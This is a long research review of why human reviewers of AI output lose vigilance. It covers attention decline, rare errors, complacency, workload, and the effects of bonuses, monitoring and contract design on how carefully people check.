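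With the small losses, d′ fell by about 0.08 a minute over ten minutes. When people still faced the large loss, d′ did not fall significantly in any of the three groups that had already done one session of the task. Among people who began with the large-loss version, it fell in one group and not clearly in another. The same team had earlier found that steady small rewards improved performance throughout but did not slow its decline. Esterman and colleagues suggest that small rewards motivate people less as the task goes on because there is less left to win, whereas the large loss of $18 stayed at stake. Depletion alone can hardly explain these results, although each group had only about 18 people and ten minutes is a short time to keep watch.

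A promise of free time slows the decline in attention but doesn't stop it. In *Inattention over time-on-task*, Drody, Pereira and colleagues (2025) analysed 284 students who did a repetitive letter-matching task online and could turn on a video while they worked. The researchers told some of them that they might leave early if they did well. These students' hit rate and reported motivation fell more gradually than the other students' did, but they enjoyed the task no more, rating it 2.68 out of 7 compared with 2.64. Self-determination theory would class working for such a reward as controlled motivation, so the experiment doesn't show that people who believe in a task can stay attentive for longer.

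Evidence on interest is weaker. In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025) asked 310 students to press a key for every digit except 3 for ten minutes. The students' accuracy score fell by about 7 per cent between the first and last thirds of the task, and it tended to fall more in those whose minds wandered increasingly. Students who said they were more motivated or interested showed a smaller rise in mind wandering, but their accuracy did not fall significantly less. All the students rated their motivation after the task, when those whose minds had wandered might well have concluded that they weren't very motivated.

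Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory accounts for the vigilance decrement and that motivation, control of attention and mind wandering probably interact. Timing can help an employer recognise the decrement, because it should mostly disappear overnight. If an auditor catches 80 per cent of errors in the first half-hour of every shift and 50 per cent in the last, long watches are the likely cause. A fall from 80 to 50 per cent in the first half-hour's figure over six months has some other cause.

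By this test, the decrement might explain the results of Anthropic's testers, who saw dozens of prompts in one sitting, but it can hardly explain why approvals rose among GitHub reviewers, whose reviews were spread over months.

### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. Wolfe and colleagues helped establish this low-prevalence effect in studies of visual search, the kind of task that baggage screeners and radiologists do. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in medical image labelling, which companies use to train AI.

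In an experiment that was later reanalysed, students sorted photographs of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and others. When one cell in ten was a blast, and the students knew this, they missed 51.1 per cent of the blasts. When blasts were more common, they missed a smaller share but raised more false alarms. We would expect this if people demand stronger evidence for something they rarely see.

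Adding reviewers may not help, because they all face the same rare errors and tend to make the same mistake. Suppose three reviewers each have a 40 per cent chance of catching a faulty output. Even if they err independently, a majority vote will catch it only about 35 per cent of the time. Epping and colleagues likewise found in the students' answers that larger groups missed more blasts when blasts were rarest.

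Their field experiment, in which 290 people labelled cells on a commercial app and competed for small prizes, makes it easier to rule out motivation. A third of the images came with feedback on the right answer, and the researchers varied the share of blasts among these. Blasts made up a fifth of the images without feedback. When the share among images with feedback was 20 per cent, annotators missed roughly 35 to 40 per cent of the blasts among those without it. When the share was 50 per cent, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. If the more even mix had made the task more interesting, both kinds of error should have fallen.

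Some annotators gave a probability that each cell was a blast, instead of a yes or no. With feedback at 20 per cent, the researchers averaged nine people's probabilities and corrected the averages using the images with known answers. The corrected averages missed about 9 per cent of the blasts, with false alarms at about 3 per cent, while majority votes of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28 per cent. The correction could only recover information already in the probabilities, so the annotators had evidently looked and noticed something about many of the cells that would have been labelled healthy by majority vote.

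The errors that reviewers of AI output look for may be much rarer than one in ten, which could make the effect stronger. But sorting cells takes a quick judgement about a single image, while someone reviewing a long piece of code also has to decide when to stop reading, and a bored reviewer might stop sooner. Rare errors and low motivation could therefore both increase misses.

### Better AI, less effort

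Reviewers may also relax because they know the machine is good. Complacency means checking a machine less than its error rate warrants. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to read 44 job applications each and pick out the candidates who were good at maths. The applicants had taken an international skills test, so the right answers were known. The recruiters received their usual hourly rate, plus up to $20 for accuracy. Some worked alone, and others had recommendations from an AI system that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent, or always. Those with AI help knew roughly how accurate their system was.

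| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent on each application | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| AI recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

Recruiters with the worse AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the better one. They also followed its advice less, by more than its lower accuracy would explain. If recruiters ignored the AI, were right 72 per cent of the time and made mistakes unrelated to the AI's, they would have agreed with the better system on about 65 per cent of applications and with the worse one on about 61 per cent.

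The experiment is weak evidence that better AI leads to worse decisions, though people often cite it as proof. The difference in accuracy between 75.4 and 74.4 per cent could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the worse AI did better only on a score that also took account of their confidence, and that difference was borderline (p between 0.05 and 0.06). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the results for time and effort. Collins also points out that the instructions not only gave different accuracy figures but also said that one system had performed "very well" and the other "well", so the recruiters may have responded more to this wording than to the figures.

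Dell'Acqua explains the loss of effort with a model in which recruiters want the right answer but dislike the effort of checking. A correct decision is worth 1, checking always reveals the right answer, and the effort of checking subtracts C. A recruiter will therefore check only if the chance that the AI is wrong is greater than C. If C is 0.1, the recruiter will check a recommendation that is 85 per cent likely to be right but not one that is 95 per cent likely.

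This model predicts that people will check less as soon as they learn how good the AI is, even if they stay just as motivated, whereas lost motivation should develop as the work goes on. The recruiters' accuracy was about the same in the first and second halves of the main task, which fits the model, but a one-hour job is too short to rule out a slower decline.

### When checking less is right

Collins notes that the recruiters with the better AI made the correct decision 74 per cent of the time, but would have been correct 85 per cent of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. By that standard, they trusted the AI too little.

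Trust calibration means checking a system more or less closely depending on how reliable it has proved. Suppose a check costs £2 in reviewer time and finds 80 per cent of faults, and a missed fault costs £100. The check is worth doing if more than 2.5 per cent of outputs are faulty (2 ÷ (0.8 × 100)). If the AI's fault rate falls from 5 to 1 per cent, a sensible reviewer will stop checking these outputs. If a missed fault costs £10,000, the reviewer should keep checking until the rate falls below 0.025 per cent.

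There is good evidence that people can worsen the results of an AI that outperforms them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Where the AI was better than people, the two together did worse than the AI alone by about 0.54 standard deviations. The combination beat both by about 0.46 where people were better. In one set of experiments they describe, by Cabrera and colleagues, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent.

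AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023, so human review probably lowers the average score on more tasks now. But review can be worthwhile even when it lowers the average, because some errors do much more harm than others. For example, a reviewer who wrongly rejects ten harmless commands lowers overall accuracy, even if they also stop one that would have deleted a company's database.

A reviewer with justified trust should keep checking outputs that are risky or unfamiliar, while one who has lost motivation might neglect those too. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, users of AI agents said they checked less when little was at stake or when they were confident in the AI, which seems reasonable. But they also checked less when they were short of time or uninterested in the task, neither of which makes an error less likely.

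Researchers could separate these influences by telling reviewers the true error rate and recording how much they check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) sets up a test of this kind for an AI reviewer, which has to look up a company's accounts one line at a time to check the figures in a draft. The number of look-ups measures its effort. The same test would work with people. If those who found the task dull looked up fewer lines at the same error rate, justified trust could not be the whole explanation.

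Reviewers can also keep trusting an AI after the evidence for that trust is out of date. Once they stop checking, they stop finding errors, which makes the AI look reliable. To keep their trust calibrated, they need to keep checking at least a random sample of its output, even when that seems unnecessary.

### Too much to review

A person supervising ten coding agents that each ask for approval every five minutes has 30 seconds for each request. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that such a supervisor has to keep track of each agent's plan, the tools it is using and what it has already done, and that current interfaces do little to help. This is nearly the opposite of Mackworth's clock test, in which people had too little to do.

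*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that approval fatigue can last a long time before any failure reveals it. Like the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, it draws on earlier research rather than a new experiment with people who supervise agents. The growing delays in the GitHub review records fit overload but could have other causes.

Fatigue and lack of time are different problems, although a heavy queue can cause both. In an experiment by Hopstaken and colleagues, which Esterman and colleagues summarise, people worked on a demanding task for two hours. Their performance declined and their pupils, which widen with mental effort, reacted less. Both recovered when the experimenters offered a reward. The participants could still do the task but had become less willing to make the effort, so fatigue may reduce scrutiny partly by reducing motivation. But a reviewer who has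 30 seconds to judge a command that takes two minutes to understand will miss errors however rested and motivated they are.

An employer could distinguish fatigue from under-stimulation by giving some reviewers a light queue and others a heavy one for the same three hours. Fatigue should lower catch rates more in the heavy queue, while under-stimulation should lower them more in the light one. To test for lack of time, the employer could halve the queue and change nothing else.

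### Wanting to find errors but no longer able to

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and argue that long use can weaken the skills that oversight needs. A programmer who has spent two years approving code without writing any might read every line of a change and still not see why it is wrong. Newcomers could be worse off, because they may never acquire these skills.

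It is hard to say how common this loss of skill is. Much of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns people who use AI to do their work, not people whose job is to check AI output, and careful checking might preserve some skill. Some people do fail to understand a problem even when they are trying. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, a few participants produced evidence of a hidden fault but didn't see what it meant. The experiment lasted only one session, though, so it can't show that they had lost an ability they once had.

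Lost skill should leave a different pattern of misses from lost motivation. An unmotivated reviewer will miss even obvious errors, because they aren't reading. A motivated reviewer who has lost skill will catch the obvious errors but miss the subtle ones, and may take longer than before. The simplest test is to give reviewers plenty of time and a generous reward for finding the faults in a few outputs. If they still miss faults they would have found a year ago, they need practice.

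### What each explanation predicts

An employer who doesn't know why catch rates have fallen could try several changes and see which helps. The table shows how each change should affect the catch rate. "More pay" means a bonus for each real error found.

| Explanation | Rest break | Change of task | Higher error rate | Clearer purpose | More pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost autonomous motivation | Little lasting effect | Rises if the new task offers more choice or feedback | May rise, as finding errors shows skill | Rises | Rises, but may fall when the bonus ends |
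| Depleted attention | Rises | Rises if the new task is easier | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Under-stimulation | Rises briefly | Rises | Rises | May rise | Rises |
| Rare errors | No effect | No effect if errors stay rare | Rises, with more false alarms | Little effect | Rises, with more false alarms |
| Complacency | No effect | No effect if the AI is equally trusted | Rises once reviewers notice | Rises if it shows that errors matter | Rises |
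| Justified trust | No effect | No effect if the AI is equally reliable | Rises once reviewers notice | Rises only if the stakes prove higher than reviewers thought | Rises, perhaps at too high a cost |
| Lack of time | No effect | No effect if the workload stays the same | Falls, as errors take time to handle | No effect | Little effect |
| Mental fatigue | Rises | Rises if the new task is lighter | May fall | Little effect | Rises for a while |
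| Lost skill | No effect | Rises slowly if the new task gives practice | Little effect | No effect | Little effect |

Paying reviewers a bonus is a poor test of the cause, because it should raise the catch rate under most of these explanations. Explaining the purpose of their work is a better test, since it should help most if they have lost autonomous motivation. In the image-labelling experiment, explaining the purpose did not make workers significantly more accurate. That counts slightly against lost motivation as a cause of careless work, although those workers had only just started and had little motivation to lose.

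Depleted attention, rare errors, lack of time and justified trust are the most direct alternatives to lost motivation as an explanation, because each could lower catch rates even if reviewers stayed just as motivated. If one of them explains the whole decline, making the job more satisfying won't restore the catch rate.

Complacency and lost motivation can combine to reduce checking. In Dell'Acqua's model, boredom would raise C, the cost of checking. Suppose the AI is 90 per cent likely to be right. A reviewer for whom C is 0.05 will check the output, but one for whom C has risen to 0.15 will not. As the AI improves, a bored reviewer will therefore start trusting it at a lower level of reliability than an interested one.

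Rare errors and lost skill can also reduce motivation by making reviewers feel less competent. If they then read less, they get less practice and find even fewer errors. An employer who steps in late may have to retrain these reviewers as well as give them a reason to care.

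## Can pay and monitoring crowd out careful checking?

A bonus for finding errors should make most reviewers look harder while it lasts, but may leave them less careful once it ends. Suppose a team of auditors catches 60 per cent of faulty outputs, and a bonus raises this to 70 per cent until the employer withdraws it. If the rate then returns to 60 per cent, the bonus has stopped working. If it falls to 50 per cent, while auditors who never had a bonus still catch 60 per cent, the bonus has crowded out some of the care the team used to take for its own reasons. A bonus or monitoring scheme could also make checking worse from the start, if it destroys more motivation than it adds.

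### Pay, stop paying and watch

Edward Deci used a comparison of this kind in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971). As Ryan and colleagues describe it, 24 people came to three sessions on different days to work on the Soma puzzle, a set of blocks that fit into various shapes. Halfway through the first and last sessions, the experimenter made an excuse and left them alone for eight minutes with the puzzles and some magazines, while an observer secretly timed how long they kept working on the puzzles.

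In the second session, one group earned $1 for each puzzle they solved. In the third, the experimenter told them that the money had run out, and they spent much less of their free time on the puzzles than they had in the first session. The time also fell in the unpaid group, but by less. Deci concluded that the money had reduced people's interest in the puzzles, though the difference between the groups was only marginally significant.

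Deci also tested the idea at a college newspaper with two teams of four headline writers. One team got 50 cents a headline for three weeks, then heard that the money had run out. Over the following weeks, the other team kept getting faster, while the team that had lost its bonus hardly improved and tended to miss more work. With only one team in each condition, almost any other difference between them could explain this result. Deci also treated speed as a sign of intrinsic motivation, which would be a bad assumption for reviewers because they can work faster by not reading what they review.

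Psychologists soon disputed the experiments. Calder (1975), in *The Interaction of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation*, listed several problems with the experiments' methods. A later direct replication of the puzzle experiment, again with 24 students, did not find the effect. The free time students spent on the puzzles fell in both groups and varied greatly between individuals.

Neither experiment provides much evidence. If pay per puzzle reduces free-time activity by about a third of a standard deviation, a simple comparison of two groups of twelve has only about a one in eight chance of detecting it. The case for crowding out therefore depends on the many later experiments.

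### A long dispute over rewards

*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies. *When Do Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Intrinsic Motivation?* (Lehtivuori, 2023) is a similar analysis of 158 articles, 125 of which reported laboratory experiments. The table shows, in standard deviations, how rewards affected what people did in their free time once the rewards had stopped.

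| Type of reward | Rough equivalent in review work | Deci, Koestner and Ryan | Lehtivuori |
|---|---|---|---|
| For working on the task | A payment for each hour spent rating | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| For completing the task | A payment for each finished rating | −0.36 | −0.48 |
| For doing the task well | A bonus for accurate ratings | −0.28 | −0.24 |
| Positive feedback | Praise for a well-judged rating | +0.33 | +0.33 |

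An effect of −0.40 is noticeable, but the rewarded and unrewarded groups still overlap a lot. If you picked one person at random from each group, the rewarded person would spend less free time on the task in about 61 per cent of such pairs. Lehtivuori found no significant effect for unexpected rewards or for rewards that did not depend on doing the task.

Judith Cameron and colleagues interpreted this literature differently. A 1994 meta-analysis by Cameron and Pierce found the undermining effect minimal and of little consequence for schools. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, replied that the 1994 analysis was seriously flawed and its conclusions wrong. Another meta-analysis by Cameron and colleagues, published the same year as that reply, found that rewards tied to people's level of performance either increased intrinsic motivation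 or made no difference, according to Bardach and Murayama in *The role of rewards in motivation*.

This disagreement matters for review work because employers would most like to reward good performance. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure motivation. In Lehtivuori's analysis, people rewarded for doing well spent less free time on the task afterwards but said they found it slightly more interesting (+0.11). Perhaps they learned from the reward that they were good at the task, but also learned not to do it without a reward.

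Neither measure directly captures how carefully people work, which is what an employer needs to know. An annotator who won't rate answers during a lunch break may still check every fact on paid time. The experiments would be more informative if researchers had also measured how carefully people worked after the reward ended.

Bardach and Murayama mention the idea that free-time activity may drop because people find the task disappointing compared with when it was rewarded, rather than because they have lost interest. If this is right, the drop might fade as the memory of the reward does. They themselves propose that rewards help people start something they have little interest in, but can interfere once people have come to enjoy it. An annotator who dreads the work might therefore gain from a bonus in the first month, while an expert who already likes finding errors might not.

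Evidence from real jobs is much weaker than evidence from laboratories. Lehtivuori combined 42 samples of workers and found no overall relationship between rewards and intrinsic motivation. Workers with higher base salaries or more positive feedback reported somewhat more intrinsic motivation (a correlation of 0.19 for each). Performance pay had no clear relationship with intrinsic motivation (0.05), and the results differed greatly between samples. Where workers felt that performance pay was more controlling than informative, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.10), as cognitive evaluation theory predicts. But workers who already dislike their jobs may also be quicker to see a bonus as an attempt to control them.

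Lehtivuori suggests several reasons why laboratory and workplace results differ. Experimenters ask about one task just after a reward for it has ended, whereas workplace surveys cover the whole job, usually while the pay scheme is still running. An annotator might lose interest in rating answers without liking the job any less, and a survey would miss the change.

### When a little money is worse than none

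Deci made no claim about how people behave while they can still earn a reward. Economists have studied this more closely because most pay schemes are meant to last. In *Pay Enough* (1998), later published as *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini gave 160 students at the University of Haifa a 50-question test, with questions chosen so that effort mattered more than knowledge. Every student got 60 shekels (about $17) for taking part, and three of the four groups also earned money for each correct answer.

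| Payment per correct answer | Average number correct | Students with no correct answers (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.4 | 4 |
| 0.1 shekels (about 3 US cents) | 23.1 | 8 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 | 0 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 | 0 |

The tiny payment seems to have made students do worse than no payment, while the larger payments made them do better. Raising the payment from one shekel to three made no further difference. Gneezy and Rustichini think that any mention of money makes people treat the task as a commercial exchange, in which three cents is a poor offer. Other economists have suggested that people may take an offer of payment as a sign that the task is dull or hard.

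The evidence that the tiny payment did harm is fairly weak. The difference between the tiny payment and no payment was borderline (p = 0.09), and much of it came from students who barely tried. Students who answered at least 16 questions correctly averaged 30.7 correct answers with the tiny payment and 33.1 with none, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

A second experiment had a similar result. Pairs of high-school students collected money for charity from door to door. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, pairs paid a 1 per cent commission collected 154, and pairs paid 10 per cent collected 219. The difference between no commission and 1 per cent was again borderline (p = 0.10). The 10 per cent commission did not raise collections above the unpaid level, perhaps because these students already had a good reason to collect.

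Managers may not realize that a small payment can make performance worse. Gneezy and Rustichini told 53 other students that they would earn one shekel for each question a test-taker got right, and let them choose whether to give the test-taker a tenth of that shekel. Forty-six chose to pay, so on average they gave up money and got a worse result.

A bonus of a few cents for each AI error found could have a similar effect on salaried staff who used to look for errors as part of their job. It is less likely to affect annotators who have always been paid a few cents a rating, because they already see the work as a commercial exchange.

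### What people do when someone checks up on them

Monitoring could crowd out care even when no pay is involved, by showing people that their employer doesn't trust them. Falk and Kosfeld published the best-known test of this idea in 2006. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Ploner and Ziegelmeyer, 2007) describes one version, in which a player called the agent starts with 120 units of money and decides how many to give to another player, the principal. The principal receives two units for every unit the agent gives. Before the agent decides, the principal can require the agent to give at least 10 units.

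In this game, control makes agents who would give little give more, but it can also make generous agents give less. Suppose one agent would freely give 4 units and another would give 40. Control makes the first agent give 10. If the second feels insulted and gives only 30, the principal gets 40 in total, instead of the 44 that trusting both would have brought. Falk and Kosfeld found that the drop in giving could be large enough to leave the principal worse off.

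Later experiments mostly found that control did less harm. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated two versions of the game four times with 476 people. Some agents gave less when the principal controlled them, but usually not by enough to cancel the benefit of control. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer had earlier called their own attempt an "unsuccessful replication", though they too found that control led some agents to give less. In another experiment with a similar game, control did reduce what agents gave, so the question remains open.

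Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also asked people how motivated they would feel in imaginary jobs with and without control. The answers resembled those in the original study, but people's behaviour in the game did not. To find out why, the researchers had another 228 people play for a flat fee, so their choices no longer affected anyone's earnings. The hidden costs then outweighed the benefits. People apparently punish control more readily when it costs them nothing. Annotators asked about a planned monitoring scheme will therefore probably sound more hostile to it than they turn out to be.

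Control is less useful in reviewing than in the game because an employer cannot compel attention. A compulsory transfer takes real money from the agent, but if reviewers must keep each output open for a minute, the careless ones can look at their phones until the minute is up. Careful reviewers may still resent the rule, so the employer still faces the hidden cost of control but loses much of the benefit.

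The harm may also continue after the incentives are removed. *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation* (Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein, 2025) reports eight experiments in which a principal offers an agent a wage and asks for a level of effort between 1 and 20. Each unit of effort above the first costs the agent 7 and brings the principal 35. The agent keeps the wage whatever effort they choose, so a selfish agent would choose 1, but many choose more in return for a good wage.

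In some rounds, the principal could also set a fine of up to 80 for falling short of the requested effort, or a bonus of up to 80 for meeting it. An incentive of 80 is enough to make a selfish agent choose an effort of 12, which costs 77, but not 13, which costs 84. Any effort above 12 was therefore voluntary. When a contract made the requested effort worthwhile for a selfish agent, agents did no more than the incentive required, although they were willing to cooperate voluntarily under other contracts. Cooperation also remained lower after the fines and bonuses ended, and this effect was largest when the same two people kept working together.

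The lasting harm most likely arose because the principals offered lower wages after using incentives. Agents responded to a low wage much as they would have before. If the same happened in a company, a manager might scrap a bonus scheme and then pay reviewers less generously than before. The reviewers would check less carefully, and the manager might blame lost motivation when the cause was the lower pay.

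Agents in these games provide effort by choosing a number, so they have no actual task to find interesting or dull. When they give less after being controlled, or after an incentive ends, they have lost goodwill towards the other person, not enjoyment of the work. The games are therefore more relevant to permission prompts than the puzzle experiments, because a reviewer who is bored by every prompt may still read them out of loyalty to a team that has treated them well.

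### Do incentives change performance at all?

A bonus might also have little effect either way. Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, gathered 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies of work, school grades, games and charitable acts such as giving blood. They converted each estimate to a partial correlation, which is 0 if incentives make no difference and 1 if they explain performance perfectly after accounting for other factors. The average was 0.046.

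Even this small figure is probably too high because of publication bias. Economists expect incentives to work, so they may doubt a result that shows no effect and leave it unpublished, or reanalyse the data until an effect appears. Small, imprecise studies need large effects to reach statistical significance, so if journals favour significant results, the least precise published estimates tend to be the largest. Cala and colleagues found this pattern, and one of their models implies that significant positive estimates are almost three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

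After correction, the average correlation fell to about 0.02. If half the people in a study received an incentive, a randomly chosen person with the incentive would then outperform one without it about 51 per cent of the time. In field experiments, the corrected effects were zero or tiny whatever the task, the reward or the people involved. In laboratory experiments, an effect of about 0.07 remained. The laboratory result fits the earlier finding that the threat of losing $18 kept people attentive for ten minutes, but the field results suggest that an employer shouldn't count on a similar effect over months of ordinary work.

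Crowding out could explain why incentives do so little, since a bonus that removes as much motivation as it adds would leave performance unchanged. But in theory this should happen mainly with appealing tasks, and before correction the average effect of incentives was larger for appealing tasks (0.069) than for unappealing ones (0.025). Cala and colleagues note that researchers decide which tasks count as appealing, and participants may disagree. They also suggest that rewards might distract people from the work, which could happen with any task.

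An average near zero can include large effects in both directions, and median results for individual studies ranged from about −0.3 to 0.5. Only 147 of the estimates concern performance at work, and most estimates in the collection measure quantity. An employer can reasonably conclude that a typical bonus will not greatly improve or harm reviewers' work, but can infer little from the average about a badly designed bonus.

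### Referees who lost their bonus

Academic referees resemble reviewers of AI output much more than puzzle-solvers do. They read someone else's work, look for faults and advise an editor whether to accept it. They usually do this out of interest or professional duty rather than for money, so they have a motivation that pay or monitoring could crowd out.

In *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (2014), Chetty, Saez and Sándor randomly assigned 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* to four groups. One group had six weeks to submit a report and another had four. A third received $100 for meeting the four-week deadline. The fourth learned that the journal would publicly post how long each referee took, a form of monitoring.

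The shorter deadline made referees faster, and the $100 payment made them faster still. Public posting had a smaller effect overall but worked especially well on tenured professors, who responded less to deadlines and cash. None of these measures had much effect on the quality of the reports. After the payments ended, referees who had been eligible for them were no slower than those who had the same deadline without payment.

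This study is the best evidence against crowding out in review work, because the researchers observed real reviewers both while they were paid and after the payments stopped. No harm appeared, although Gneezy and Rustichini's results might have led one to expect some, since $100 is a modest sum for a professor's expert opinion.

The experiment gives less evidence about how carefully referees read after the payments ended. Chetty and colleagues compared how long referees took at that point, and a referee who had stopped caring could easily meet a deadline by reading less. The $100 also rewarded punctuality, so referees had no reason to take it as a judgment of how carefully they read.

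Referees must also write a report that an editor will read, and a careless report may embarrass them, so they have a reason to stay careful even if their interest fades. Someone who approves a coding agent's commands writes nothing and may never hear about a mistake, so the same loss of interest could do more damage.

### When reviewers are at risk

Most reviewers took up the work as a paid job rather than a hobby, so crowding out is less likely than it was in the puzzle experiments. Lehtivuori's results give no sign that a higher base salary does harm. The risk comes from changes to how reviewers are paid or monitored, such as a new bonus for each review or software that records their screens.

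Crowding out also requires that reviewers have some motivation of their own. Dorner and Lancsar (2023), in *Don't pay the highly motivated too much*, predict that it is more likely when people are highly motivated at the start. A volunteer who reviews AI-written code for an open-source project out of pride in the software would therefore be at greater risk than an annotator who took the first job available. But people who find the work dull can still withdraw goodwill, as in the experiments on control and cooperation.

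The effect of a monitoring scheme therefore depends on who is being monitored. Suppose careless reviewers catch 20 per cent of errors and careful ones catch 80 per cent. A minimum reading time raises the careless reviewers' rate to 25 per cent but annoys the careful ones, whose rate falls to 65 per cent. The average catch rate then rises from 26 to 29 per cent if one reviewer in ten is careful, but falls from 38 to 37 per cent if three in ten are. The employer could avoid the loss by applying the rule only to reviewers who have missed known errors, provided the others think this is fair.

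The effect of a bonus also depends on what it rewards. A bonus for finding real errors gives reviewers a reason to check carefully even if they have lost their own reasons, so any crowding out will stay hidden until the bonus ends. If the bonus depends on the number of reviews instead, reviewers who have lost their own reasons get no new reason to check carefully, and the employer may mistake a rise in output for success.

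Temporary bonuses deserve particular caution. A company with a backlog of AI outputs might offer reviewers an extra dollar for each one they clear in December, then withdraw the offer in January. This closely resembles Deci's experiment, and it also rewards speed. Hiring more reviewers for the month, or paying the existing ones overtime at their normal rate, would clear the backlog without paying per approval.

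The effect of monitoring by AI systems, which could become more common, is less clear. Reviewers might find a machine's judgement less insulting than a supervisor's, or they might resent having to satisfy the kind of system they are supposed to oversee. Abel (2025) registered a relevant experiment, *The Effect of AI vs Human Monitoring on Intrinsic Motivation*, in which volunteers write fundraising messages for a charity, with or without a financial incentive, and learn that a person or an AI system will evaluate them. The registry entry listed no results when last updated in February 2026. Any loss of motivation might also be larger in this experiment than among people who approve commands all day, because writing for a good cause is more appealing than most review work.

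## Why does paying for accuracy fail when AI rarely errs, and do planted errors help?

Even if accuracy bonuses don't crowd out reviewers' own motivation, they give reviewers little reason to check an AI system that is nearly always right, because a reviewer can earn almost the whole bonus without reading anything. Suppose a company pays £1 for each correct output, and the AI gets 99 in 100 right. A reviewer who approves 100 outputs unread will earn £99 on average, while one who catches every error will earn £100.

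The better the AI becomes, the more a company has to pay people to keep checking it, which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational manager might respond by delaying the better AI, by relying on it entirely and accepting some failures, or by choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study spent longer on each application when their AI was worse, which suggests that the last option isn't absurd.

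### What a reviewer gains by looking

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version of the result. Their model has four parts:

- p is the chance that the AI gets an item wrong;
- e is the reviewer's effort, from 0 to 1;
- q(e) is the chance that a reviewer who makes effort e will catch an error if there is one;
- c(e) is what the effort costs the reviewer, measured in money.

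The final output is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the reviewer misses it, which has a probability of p(1 − q(e)). If the company pays R for each correct output, the reviewer can expect to gain:

R × (1 − p(1 − q(e))) − c(e)

In the simplest case, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, so half effort catches half the errors, and each extra bit of effort costs more than the last. More effort then raises the reviewer's pay at a rate of Rp and their cost at a rate of e, so they stop at e = Rp, where the two rates are equal.

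| | AI wrong 10% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per correct output needed for an effort of 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Expected pay per item with that effort | 4.75 | 49.75 |
| Expected pay per item for approving everything unread | 4.50 | 49.50 |

In both cases, the effort costs the reviewer 0.125 and earns them an extra 0.25. But the company pays ten times as much with the better AI, almost all of it for answers that the AI got right by itself.

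### How far the proof reaches

Yin and colleagues prove that this happens with any pay that rises linearly with the number of correct outputs. To keep effort above a given level, expected pay per item must be at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on that level. Checking only a random sample of outputs doesn't help.

More elaborate schemes, such as a bonus for passing 98 per cent accuracy or for agreeing with other reviewers, can do better but still fail in the end. For reviewers who don't mind risk, expected pay must be at least C × log(1/p), where p is the AI's error rate and C is a different constant. This minimum grows without limit as p approaches zero, but very slowly. In the simple case, with an effort of 0.5, C is 0.25, so the minimum per item is about 0.58 when the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, 1.15 at 1 per cent and 3.45 at one error in a million. The word "collapse"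 in the paper's title therefore describes straight-line pay much better than pay in general.

The proof assumes that the company can't observe effort, that reviewers rationally weigh pay against effort, and that pay never falls below zero. If pay could fall below zero, the problem would mostly go away. When the AI is wrong 1 per cent of the time, a fine of 50 for each missed error would produce an effort of 0.5, and the reviewer would lose only 0.25 per item on average. But few people would take a job in which missing one error could cost them the pay for hundreds of items.

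Reviewers in the model also know how often the AI errs, but real reviewers may not. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI's ability affect their effort. If R is 10 and the AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a reviewer who knows this chooses an effort of 0.5, but one who believes the error rate is 1 per cent chooses 0.1.

The log(1/p) result also requires one pay rule to work at every error rate, a condition that appears only in the proof. A company that knows the error rate can design a cheaper rule. Suppose the AI is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and a reviewer gets 82 for a batch of 100 items if every final answer is right, and nothing otherwise. The reviewer will choose an effort of about 0.5, and expected pay will be about 0.50 per item instead of 49.75. Even with this effort, the reviewer will lose the whole payment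 on about four batches in ten. The company also has to find out whether all 100 answers are right, and a company that can do that has little need for the reviewer.

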